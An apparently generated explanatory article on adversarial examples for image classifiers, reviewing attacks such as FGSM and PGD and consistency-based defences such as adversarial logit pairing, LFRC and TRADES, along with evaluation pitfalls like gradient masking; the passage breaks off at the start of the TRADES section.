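# Feature consistency between clean and adversarial inputs as a defence against adversarial examples

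## What is an adversarial example, and what does it do inside a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They computed such a pattern for every network and every image they tried, and in one group of unrelated photographs, every altered image was classified as "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 fooled the classifier every time, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still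 left about half of them correctly classified.

One family of defences trains a network so that its internal features stay nearly the same under attack. Two examples are bit-plane feature consistency (BPFC), a 2020 method that compares each image with a coarsened copy, and latent feature relation consistency (LFRC), a 2023 method that compares the similarities among attacked images with those among clean ones.

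### The budget and the attacker

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour images in ten classes. It contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, according to *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced BPFC. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

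An attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once. This is an l-infinity budget, which limits the largest single change and ignores how many values change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition formally. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly puts in class $c$. Then a valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

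$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The unaltered $x$ goes by the names natural, clean or benign example.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker lacks this information, but can build a perturbation on a substitute network, which often transfers to the target, or query the target many times and adjust the image according to its outputs.

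### Making attacks and training on them

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attack runs the same machinery the other way: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every value by the full budget in that direction, in a single step:

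$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the true label.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the effect grows with the number of pixels, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large one. Random changes mostly cancel out. With 3,072 weights of equal size, randomly adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at each input typically shifts the sum by about $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,\varepsilon m \approx 55\,\varepsilon m$, compared with $3{,}072\,\varepsilon m$ when every change follows its weight's sign.

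Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one. After each step of size α it clips the image back into the budget, an operation written Π:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

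The same authors wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

At each training step, the defender runs PGD on the current batch of images (the inner maximum) and then updates the weights on the attacked versions (the outer minimum). This is standard adversarial training, and most later defences build on it or are compared with it. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) put the computation for training with an $n$-step attack at roughly $n$ times that of ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

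### From pixels to probabilities

The image enters a convolutional network as its 3,072 numbers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A high value in a feature map marks a place where some pattern is present. Near the end, many networks average each map down to a single number, which gives a vector with one entry per map. The activations of any hidden layer, including this vector, are called latent features of the image.

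A final linear layer turns this vector into ten logits, one raw score $z_i$ per class. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the true class $y$. Suppose a picture of a cat gets a logit of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probability for "cat" is 78%, and the loss is 0.25. An attack that swaps the first two logits lowers that probability to about 11% and raises the loss to 2.25.

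The budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the feature maps. Xie and colleagues describe the disturbance as growing from layer to layer until false activations overwhelm those that the real object causes. Their example is a picture of a digital clock that a 50-layer network classified as a space heater after a PGD attack with a budget of 16. In a feature map from the middle of the network, the clean image caused activity mainly in the informative parts of the picture, while the attacked copy also caused activity across irrelevant regions.

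A small difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through a network because each layer can stretch it further. If layer $k$ can stretch the difference by a factor of at most $L_k$, the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of all the $L_k$. Szegedy and colleagues computed these factors for AlexNet, an early network for large photographs, and found values between 2.75 and 11 for its five convolutional layers and between 3 and 4 for the three layers that follow. The product of all eight is roughly 790,000. This is only an upper bound, so its size alone doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small factors would have ruled them out.

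Measurements are therefore more telling. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tracked the relative change in features at each layer $l$,

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

averaged over 30 attacked images. At the top layer the change was far larger for attacked images than for images with random noise. They had also trained a denoiser to restore the clean pixels before classification. Against attacks with a budget of 16, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small remainder had simply grown again on its way up. These attacks took no account of the denoiser, so the experiment is poor evidence about any defence, but it does show that closeness in pixels is a bad guide to closeness in features.

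How steady the growth looks depends on the distance measure. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports that in the convolutional layers the disturbance grew in cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors, but not in normalised Euclidean distance, which jumped only in the fully connected layer at the end. Xie and colleagues add that feature noise is hard to compare between networks, since changing the architecture or training method rescales every feature.

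Depth can matter more than the layer-by-layer factors suggest. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature by its size across the batch. It proves that, with specially chosen weights, a network's worst-case sensitivity grows exponentially with depth even though no weight matrix stretches anything. In the proof, repeated normalisation drives apart two nearly identical inputs, only one of which has an exact redundancy among its rows or columns. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, noise that broke such redundancy lowered accuracy much more sharply than equally strong noise that preserved it.

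### Three forms of feature consistency

If an attack does its damage in the features, a defender can try to keep the features from changing. Feature consistency means that a network responds in the same way to an image and to an attacked or degraded copy of it. A defence usually enforces this by adding a penalty on disagreement between the two responses, with some weight λ, to the classification loss. The classification loss is still needed because a network could otherwise minimise the penalty by giving every image the same features, which would leave it unable to tell classes apart.

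The simplest penalty measures the difference between the logits of the two copies, for instance as $\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2$. Adversarial logit pairing applies it to clean and attacked images, while BPFC applies it to an image and its coarsened copy and uses no attack during training.

A penalty can also reduce the distance between the features of a clean input and its adversarial version at a hidden layer $l$, given by $\|f_l(x)-f_l(x')\|$. Liao and colleagues used a loss of this kind to train a second denoiser. It worked where their pixel-based denoiser had failed, at least against attacks designed without taking it into account.

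The remaining form matches relations among inputs. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, compute the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of images in a batch. This gives one similarity matrix for the clean batch and another for the attacked batch, and their method, LFRC, penalises the difference between them. This is in one respect a weaker constraint than matching features one by one, because an attack that rotated all the feature vectors in a batch together would move every vector without changing any similarity. Liu and colleagues argue that it still gives the network stronger guidance, because each image's position relative to the rest of the batch carries information that is lost when an image is compared only with its attacked copy.

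### What a robust accuracy means

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. It can only overstate the truth, since an attack that finds no adversarial example has not shown that none exists. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in many ways, always with a budget of 8:

| Attack | Attacker | Accuracy |
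|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an ordinarily trained copy | Black-box | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on another adversarially trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |

One could truthfully report this network as 86% or 46% robust, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without the name and settings of the attack.

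The rows are at least in the expected order, with more steps and more knowledge making the attack stronger. In some defences this order breaks down because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues list the symptoms, which include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget. The cause may be randomness in the defence, a step with no usable gradient (such as rounding), or just large logits. Croce and Hein point out that when the probability of the true class gets close enough to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Multiplying all logits by a constant can cause this without changing any decision. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses that masking can stop an attack without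 reducing the number of adversarial perturbations.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, the attacker can run the rounding as normal and then compute gradients as though it had changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using techniques like this one, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Defenders then began to run adaptive attacks on their own methods, with limited success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and concluded that adaptive attacks need tuning by hand for each defence.

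AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
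- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.04%, not far below the 20-step PGD result. Other models did much worse, including one whose accuracy fell from 89.48% under APGD-CE to 0% under the targeted APGD-DLR attack. For 48 of 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

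Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and later work supports treating it as only a minimum. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

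## Why are the features of adversarial examples more scattered?

The similarity matrix of a batch records how the features of its images lie relative to one another. Take the averaged feature vectors of $B$ images at one hidden layer. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, $q_i$, and the matrix is the $B \times B$ table with entries

$$M_{ij} = q_i \cdot q_j ,$$

each of which is the cosine of the angle between the features of images $i$ and $j$. An entry of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

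We can sort the rows and columns of the similarity matrix by true class and draw high similarities as bright cells. If a network gives all cats similar features, their entries form a bright square on the diagonal, so a well-separated CIFAR-10 batch appears as ten bright squares on a darker background. Liu and colleagues call such a matrix compact. In a scattered batch, the squares stand out less from the background.

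These matrices cover the first 256 test images of CIFAR-10 and come from ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, trained separately with standard adversarial training (AT), adversarial logit pairing (ALP), TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked copies. MART puts extra emphasis on examples that the network misclassifies. Under all four methods, the clean batch gave distinct squares on the diagonal and the attacked batch gave fainter ones.

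Some classes overlapped even without an attack. The squares for CIFAR-10's aeroplanes (class 0), cars (1), ships (8) and trucks (9) were the brightest. Those for birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses (2 to 7) merged into one large block, so the network's features for a cat also resembled its features for other animals. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) groups the ten classes the same way, into "Transportation" and "Animals".

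### Two cats and a dog

A case with three images and two-dimensional features shows what the matrix records. Before the attack, two cats lie at 0 and 10 degrees and a dog lies at 90. After it, the cats lie at 25 and 50 degrees and the dog at 60. With the images in that order, the clean and attacked matrices are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.98&0\\0.98&1&0.17\\0&0.17&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.91&0.82\\0.91&1&0.98\\0.82&0.98&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

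Liu and colleagues measure the gap between two such matrices by the mean absolute difference of their entries, which here is

$$DS=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}\right| = \frac{2\,(0.08+0.82+0.81)}{9}\approx 0.38 .$$

The angle between the cats' features has grown from 10 degrees to 25, but this contributes less than a twentieth of the matrix difference. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cats' and dog's features moving closer together. "Scatter" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the matrix difference measures, since reduced separation between classes can contribute much more than spread within a class.

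Suppose the average clean direction is 5 degrees for cats and 90 degrees for dogs, and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. The boundary is then at 47.5 degrees. The cat image at 50 degrees has crossed it, so the network labels it a dog. The network still labels the other two images correctly.

### Towards the nearest wrong class

The usual attack has no target class and raises the loss as steeply as it can. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of a wrong class $k$ is $p_k$, the probability that the network already gives to that class. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for the rest, this is 10.6% for "dog" and 1.4% for each of the other wrong classes. A small rise in the "dog" logit therefore adds over seven times as much loss as the same rise in any other wrong class's logit, and this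 advantage grows as "dog" gains probability. Some logits are easier to change through the pixels than others, but the attack generally moves the picture towards the wrong class that was most probable at the start.

Experiments support this. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022), untargeted attacks on cat images mostly caused them to be misclassified as dogs, and the features of cats and dogs lay close together in an ordinarily trained network. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021) studied adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that usually has a thousand classes. Of these examples, 71% were classified into one of the five classes ranked highest for the clean image.

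The same thing happens in networks trained to resist attack. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that robust CIFAR-10 models mainly confuse classes in pairs. Some pairs look alike, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Others tend to share a background, such as planes and ships, deer and frogs, or deer and birds. Attacks mostly succeeded on birds, cats, deer and dogs, which are all in the block of classes that Liu and colleagues found to be easily confused. They often failed on horses, which are also in that block.

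A class can have several such neighbours. One deer may move towards the frogs and another towards the birds, which lowers the similarity between the two deer and raises the similarity between each deer and its new neighbours. When the network is adversarially trained, the attack often runs out of budget before an image reaches another class, which scatters the features further by leaving some images between classes. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for both the fading squares and the brighter cells around them.

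### Ordinarily trained networks

Liu and colleagues compared four networks, all with some form of adversarial training, and limit their conclusion accordingly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined ordinary networks as well. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, far beyond the point where training error reaches zero. By then the features of each class had clustered around the class mean, and the ten means, measured from their common centre, were separated by equal angles of about 96 degrees. This arrangement, called neural collapse, is about as compact as a set of features can get.

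Random noise of the same size as the attack hardly disturbed this arrangement. When Su and colleagues applied a 10-step PGD attack with the usual budget of 8 and grouped the attacked images by their true labels, the class means no longer formed a recognisable pattern. When they grouped the same images by the network's wrong predictions, the pattern returned, and each group's mean pointed almost the same way as the clean mean of the predicted class. They call this "cluster leaping". The attacked features gather around the wrong classes, though less tightly than clean features gather around the right ones.

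They also ran targeted attacks in a cycle, pushing every image of class $i$ towards class $i+1$. Every attack succeeded, and the attacked class means were again spread at equal angles, in nearly the same directions as the clean ones but with unequal lengths. A matrix of cosines ignores length. After such an attack, it would still show bright squares on the diagonal because images of the same class would have moved to the same place, even though every image was misclassified.

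An exact equivalent in the toy case is to reflect the three clean images about the 45-degree line, which puts the cats at 90 and 80 degrees and the dog at 0. The network then gets all three wrong, but the similarity matrix is unchanged.

In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, Su and colleagues found that clean and attacked features both collapsed around the same class means, with the attacked features more widely spread. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, but Su and colleagues measured it on training images, which the networks classified with perfect accuracy even under attack. Collapse is much weaker on test images.

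### Where in the network the relations break down

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, followed the change layer by layer. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is a close relative of the matrix difference. Let $X$ hold the clean features of a set of images, one image per row, and $X'$ the attacked features, each with its mean subtracted. Then

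$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X')=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\;X'X'^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\;\|X'X'^\top\|}.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of feature vectors, so it measures their similarity without normalizing their lengths. A CKA of 1 means the relations among the images are the same in both sets, apart from overall scale.

In ordinarily trained networks, CKA between clean and attacked features fell to nearly zero by the final layer. This suggests that untargeted attacks, unlike the circular attack, do not usually move whole classes together, since an orderly exchange of classes would have kept CKA high. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. The CIFAR-10 network has about eighty layers, counting every convolution, activation and normalisation. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023)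 also reports that clean and attacked features are similar in adversarially trained networks, whether the networks learned from labels or by contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same image.

On two subsets of ImageNet, the early layers of ordinary networks, up to a third of all layers, showed surprisingly little change in CKA. Su and colleagues also built simple classifiers that assign an image to the class with the nearest mean at a given layer. Those based on early layers classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network got every one wrong. The attack targeted the full network's output, so one designed for these classifiers would probably do better.

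CKA has known weaknesses. Cianfarani and colleagues note that it can miss the removal of feature directions that matter for accuracy, and they warn that similarity measures reveal trends without showing how to improve a network. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) offers some reassurance. It used other similarity measures to test whether robust networks develop features similar to one another's, as earlier CKA results had indicated, and got the same answer.

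### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another measure looks only at an image's nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block a sphere of twice the radius takes in eight times as many. The growth rate reveals the dimension, two in one case and three in the other. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this idea around a single point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean examples in a batch:

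$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is 1.7 for a point with four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for a point with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value therefore means that the point's neighbours are all about equally far away and none is close by.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) for two reasons. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it tends to push an image off the thin surface on which natural images lie. The image also ends up near more than one such surface, and neighbours from several classes span more dimensions than neighbours from one class. In an ordinarily trained 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, LID was clearly higher for attacked images than for clean or randomly noisy ones. The difference appeared only in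 the fully connected layers near the end and was largest at the final softmax layer.

They then trained a detector on LID values from all layers. On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 98.9% against a strong optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, and 82.4% against a single-step attack. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so guessing would give 50%. Their own adaptive attack failed completely against this detector, but Athalye and colleagues soon bypassed it with high-confidence adversarial examples, which the model must assign to a wrong class by a large margin.

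Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied that margin. Although they trained each detector on the same attack and margin they tested it on, detection of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at a margin of 0 to 43% at 20 and 40% at 40. The AUC fell from 99% to 83%. The detector also struggled with adversarial examples transferred from another network. On handwritten digits, one high-confidence attack of this kind left the target network with under 2% accuracy, and the detector caught only about 31% of the images.

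Cluster leaping is a likely explanation for the scatter. An image that has only just crossed a boundary has neighbours on both sides, whereas one pushed deep into the wrong class is surrounded mostly by members of that class and looks more like a normal example. If so, high LID mainly indicates that images lie between classes.

More recent studies show that attacked inputs are more scattered than clean ones in some of a network's internal quantities and more orderly in others. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, studied models that place images and text in a shared feature space, and found that attacked images lie farther on average from random clean examples than their own clean originals do. Razmjoo, Sharifian and Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, estimated the dimension of the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and reported that it is lower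 for attacked images than for natural ones, the opposite of the result for features.

### Does scatter cause errors?

Liu and colleagues computed the matrix difference $DS$ and the number of correct answers lost to the attack for each batch across all of CIFAR-10. The correlation between the two was 0.491 for AT, 0.366 for TRADES and 0.428 for ALP, which they describe as moderately strong. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for 24%, 13% and 18% of the variation in lost accuracy, respectively.

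Correlations of this size could have other explanations. For example, a batch with many cats, dogs and deer would probably show both a large matrix difference and many errors, even if neither caused the other. Some correlation is also inevitable, because the final layer classifies an image from its features alone, so an attack can't change the class without changing the features. It remains uncertain whether the relations among images themselves contribute to the errors.

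Su and colleagues provide evidence that tight classes are neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Their ordinary networks had extremely compact clean features but no robustness. Their TRADES networks were robust, yet the features of each class, clean or attacked, were spread roughly ten times as widely as after adversarial training, by their measure of collapse. This leaves open whether keeping the attacked relations close to the clean ones helps, however tight or loose those are.

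In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. They compressed the features to three dimensions, then measured how far an attack moved each image's features relative to the typical distance between clean images, and how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours included its own clean version. At the higher budgets, the networks that lost the least accuracy to the attack they were trained on had the largest displacement, averaged across all three attacks. At the largest budget, attacked images in these networks had their clean version among those ten neighbours only 30% of the time. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

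Much of that reversal comes from unequal tests. The attack on which these networks did so well was a weak one, costing even an undefended network only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM at the same nominal budget. When every network faces FGSM at the largest budget, the two rankings agree:

| Training | Accuracy lost to FGSM (percentage points) | Feature displacement |
|---|---|---|
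| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| With the weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| With FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The gain in accuracy was far from proportional to the reduction in displacement, though. Training with the weaker attack achieved more than half of the reduction in displacement that FGSM training did, but only a quarter of the gain in accuracy. The number of answers a shift changes can depend more on how close the features are to a boundary than on the size of the shift. The networks were tiny and the attacks took one step each, so the exact ratios may not carry over to larger models.

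To support a causal claim, a study would have to change the relations among features while holding everything else fixed, and none of these studies does. Liu and colleagues come closest with LFRC, where they add a penalty on the matrix difference during training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

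## Is it enough to make the outputs agree?

The first consistency penalties ignored a network's hidden layers and compared only its outputs for two versions of an image. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted steadier answers under everyday distortions such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the two frames looked the same. Stability training adds random noise to each training image $x$ to make a copy $x'$, and minimises

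$$L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,D\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $D$ is, for classifiers, the cross-entropy between the two predictions. The label loss $L$ covers only the clean image. Zheng and colleagues found that training on noisy copies as if they were ordinary examples made the network underfit. On an image-ranking task, it cut the score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the higher of two noise levels.

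Random noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose, so training a network to give matching outputs on clean and noisy inputs provides almost no protection. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) applied this method, called stability training, to CIFAR-10. Their network classified 94.64% of clean images correctly, but only 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack.

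Virtual adversarial training replaces the noise with the small change that alters the prediction most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, penalise

$$D\big(p(x),\,p(x+r)\big),\qquad r=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+r)\big).$$

The search for $r$ starts from the network's current prediction and needs no label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. Miyato and colleagues designed it to lower test error when few labels are available. With a quick approximation of $r$, training takes at most three times as much computation as usual. Researchers later built defences on the idea of penalising the worst disagreement nearby, though resistance to strong attacks was not its original aim.

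### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, brought output matching into adversarial training. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|g(x_i)-g(x_i')\big\|^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy loss on a batch of $m$ clean images and their attacked copies, and $g$ gives the logits. Their reasoning was that adversarial training teaches a network to label both versions of a cat picture "cat", but gives it no information that the attacked version is closer to its own original than to any other cat. The pairing term supplies this.

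The main results were on ImageNet, where no defence had held up against strong white-box attacks. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for one particular wrong class, with a budget of 16 and at most 10 steps. Adversarial training alone kept 3.9% of images correctly classified, and ALP raised this to 27.9%. Clean accuracy was 72%.

As a control, they also paired the logits of random clean images, usually from different classes, and found surprisingly high robustness on handwritten digits. In hindsight, this looks like a warning, because it is hard to see why making a 3 and a 7 produce similar logits should protect either of them. Penalising large logits, which they called logit squeezing, did even better than this random pairing. With noise added to the training images but no attacks, it reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial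 training.

Four months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time and left 0.6% of images correctly classified. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correctly classified. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the refutation strictly applies only to the released model.

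Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions and searched for the best attack settings, with many random starting points per image. Their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 16, were as follows:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, 1 start | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
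| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, label loss on clean images only | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half clean, half attacked images, with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Attacked images only | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Attacked images only, with ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing ranks first under the weak attack but has almost no robustness under the strong one. ALP does better, keeping an advantage of about three points over training on half clean and half attacked images, but none when all the training images are attacked. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the difference between the last two rows is three images. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether ALP's remaining gains were real or came from attacks that were still too weak.

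### How a penalty can hide adversarial examples

A pairing penalty compares the network's output on each image with its output on only one attacked copy, the point where the training attack stopped. Training can reduce the penalty by making the output nearly constant under every allowed perturbation of the image, which is what the defender wants. It can also reduce the penalty by making the loss surface so uneven that the attack stops early, at a harmless point.

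Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 8 grey levels in a single direction. The margin, the true class's logit minus the highest wrong one, is 3 at the clean image. It dips to 2.8 at one grey level, returns to 3 at two, and then falls steadily to −1 at seven. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes small steps stops at one grey level, where the margin has changed by 0.2 and the squared change is a negligible 0.04. It misses the adversarial example at seven grey levels. An attack with larger steps could get past the rise between one and two grey levels, and one that started at three would reach the adversarial example by following the falling margin.

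The two evaluations found much the same thing on real loss surfaces, which have thousands of dimensions. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes made the surface bumpier, with lower loss close to the image. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starting points around individual digit images, on a network trained with clean logit pairing. For some images, only well-placed starting points raised the loss above $-\ln 0.1\approx 2.3$. Above that value, the true class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable and the attack has succeeded.

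Shrinking the logits is another shortcut to a lower penalty. Halving every logit changes no decisions but cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that ALP works partly by regularising the logits in this way, which would help explain why pairing unrelated images seemed to work.

The label loss on attacked images should discourage these shortcuts, because the network must also classify the attacked copies correctly. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the model that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained with the label loss on clean images only. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, they found that ALP trained this way had 0.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, while ALP trained with the label loss on half clean and half attacked images had 13.5%.

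### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues started from a way of dividing up a classifier's mistakes. Natural error is the share of clean images that it gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Every image that fails under attack belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

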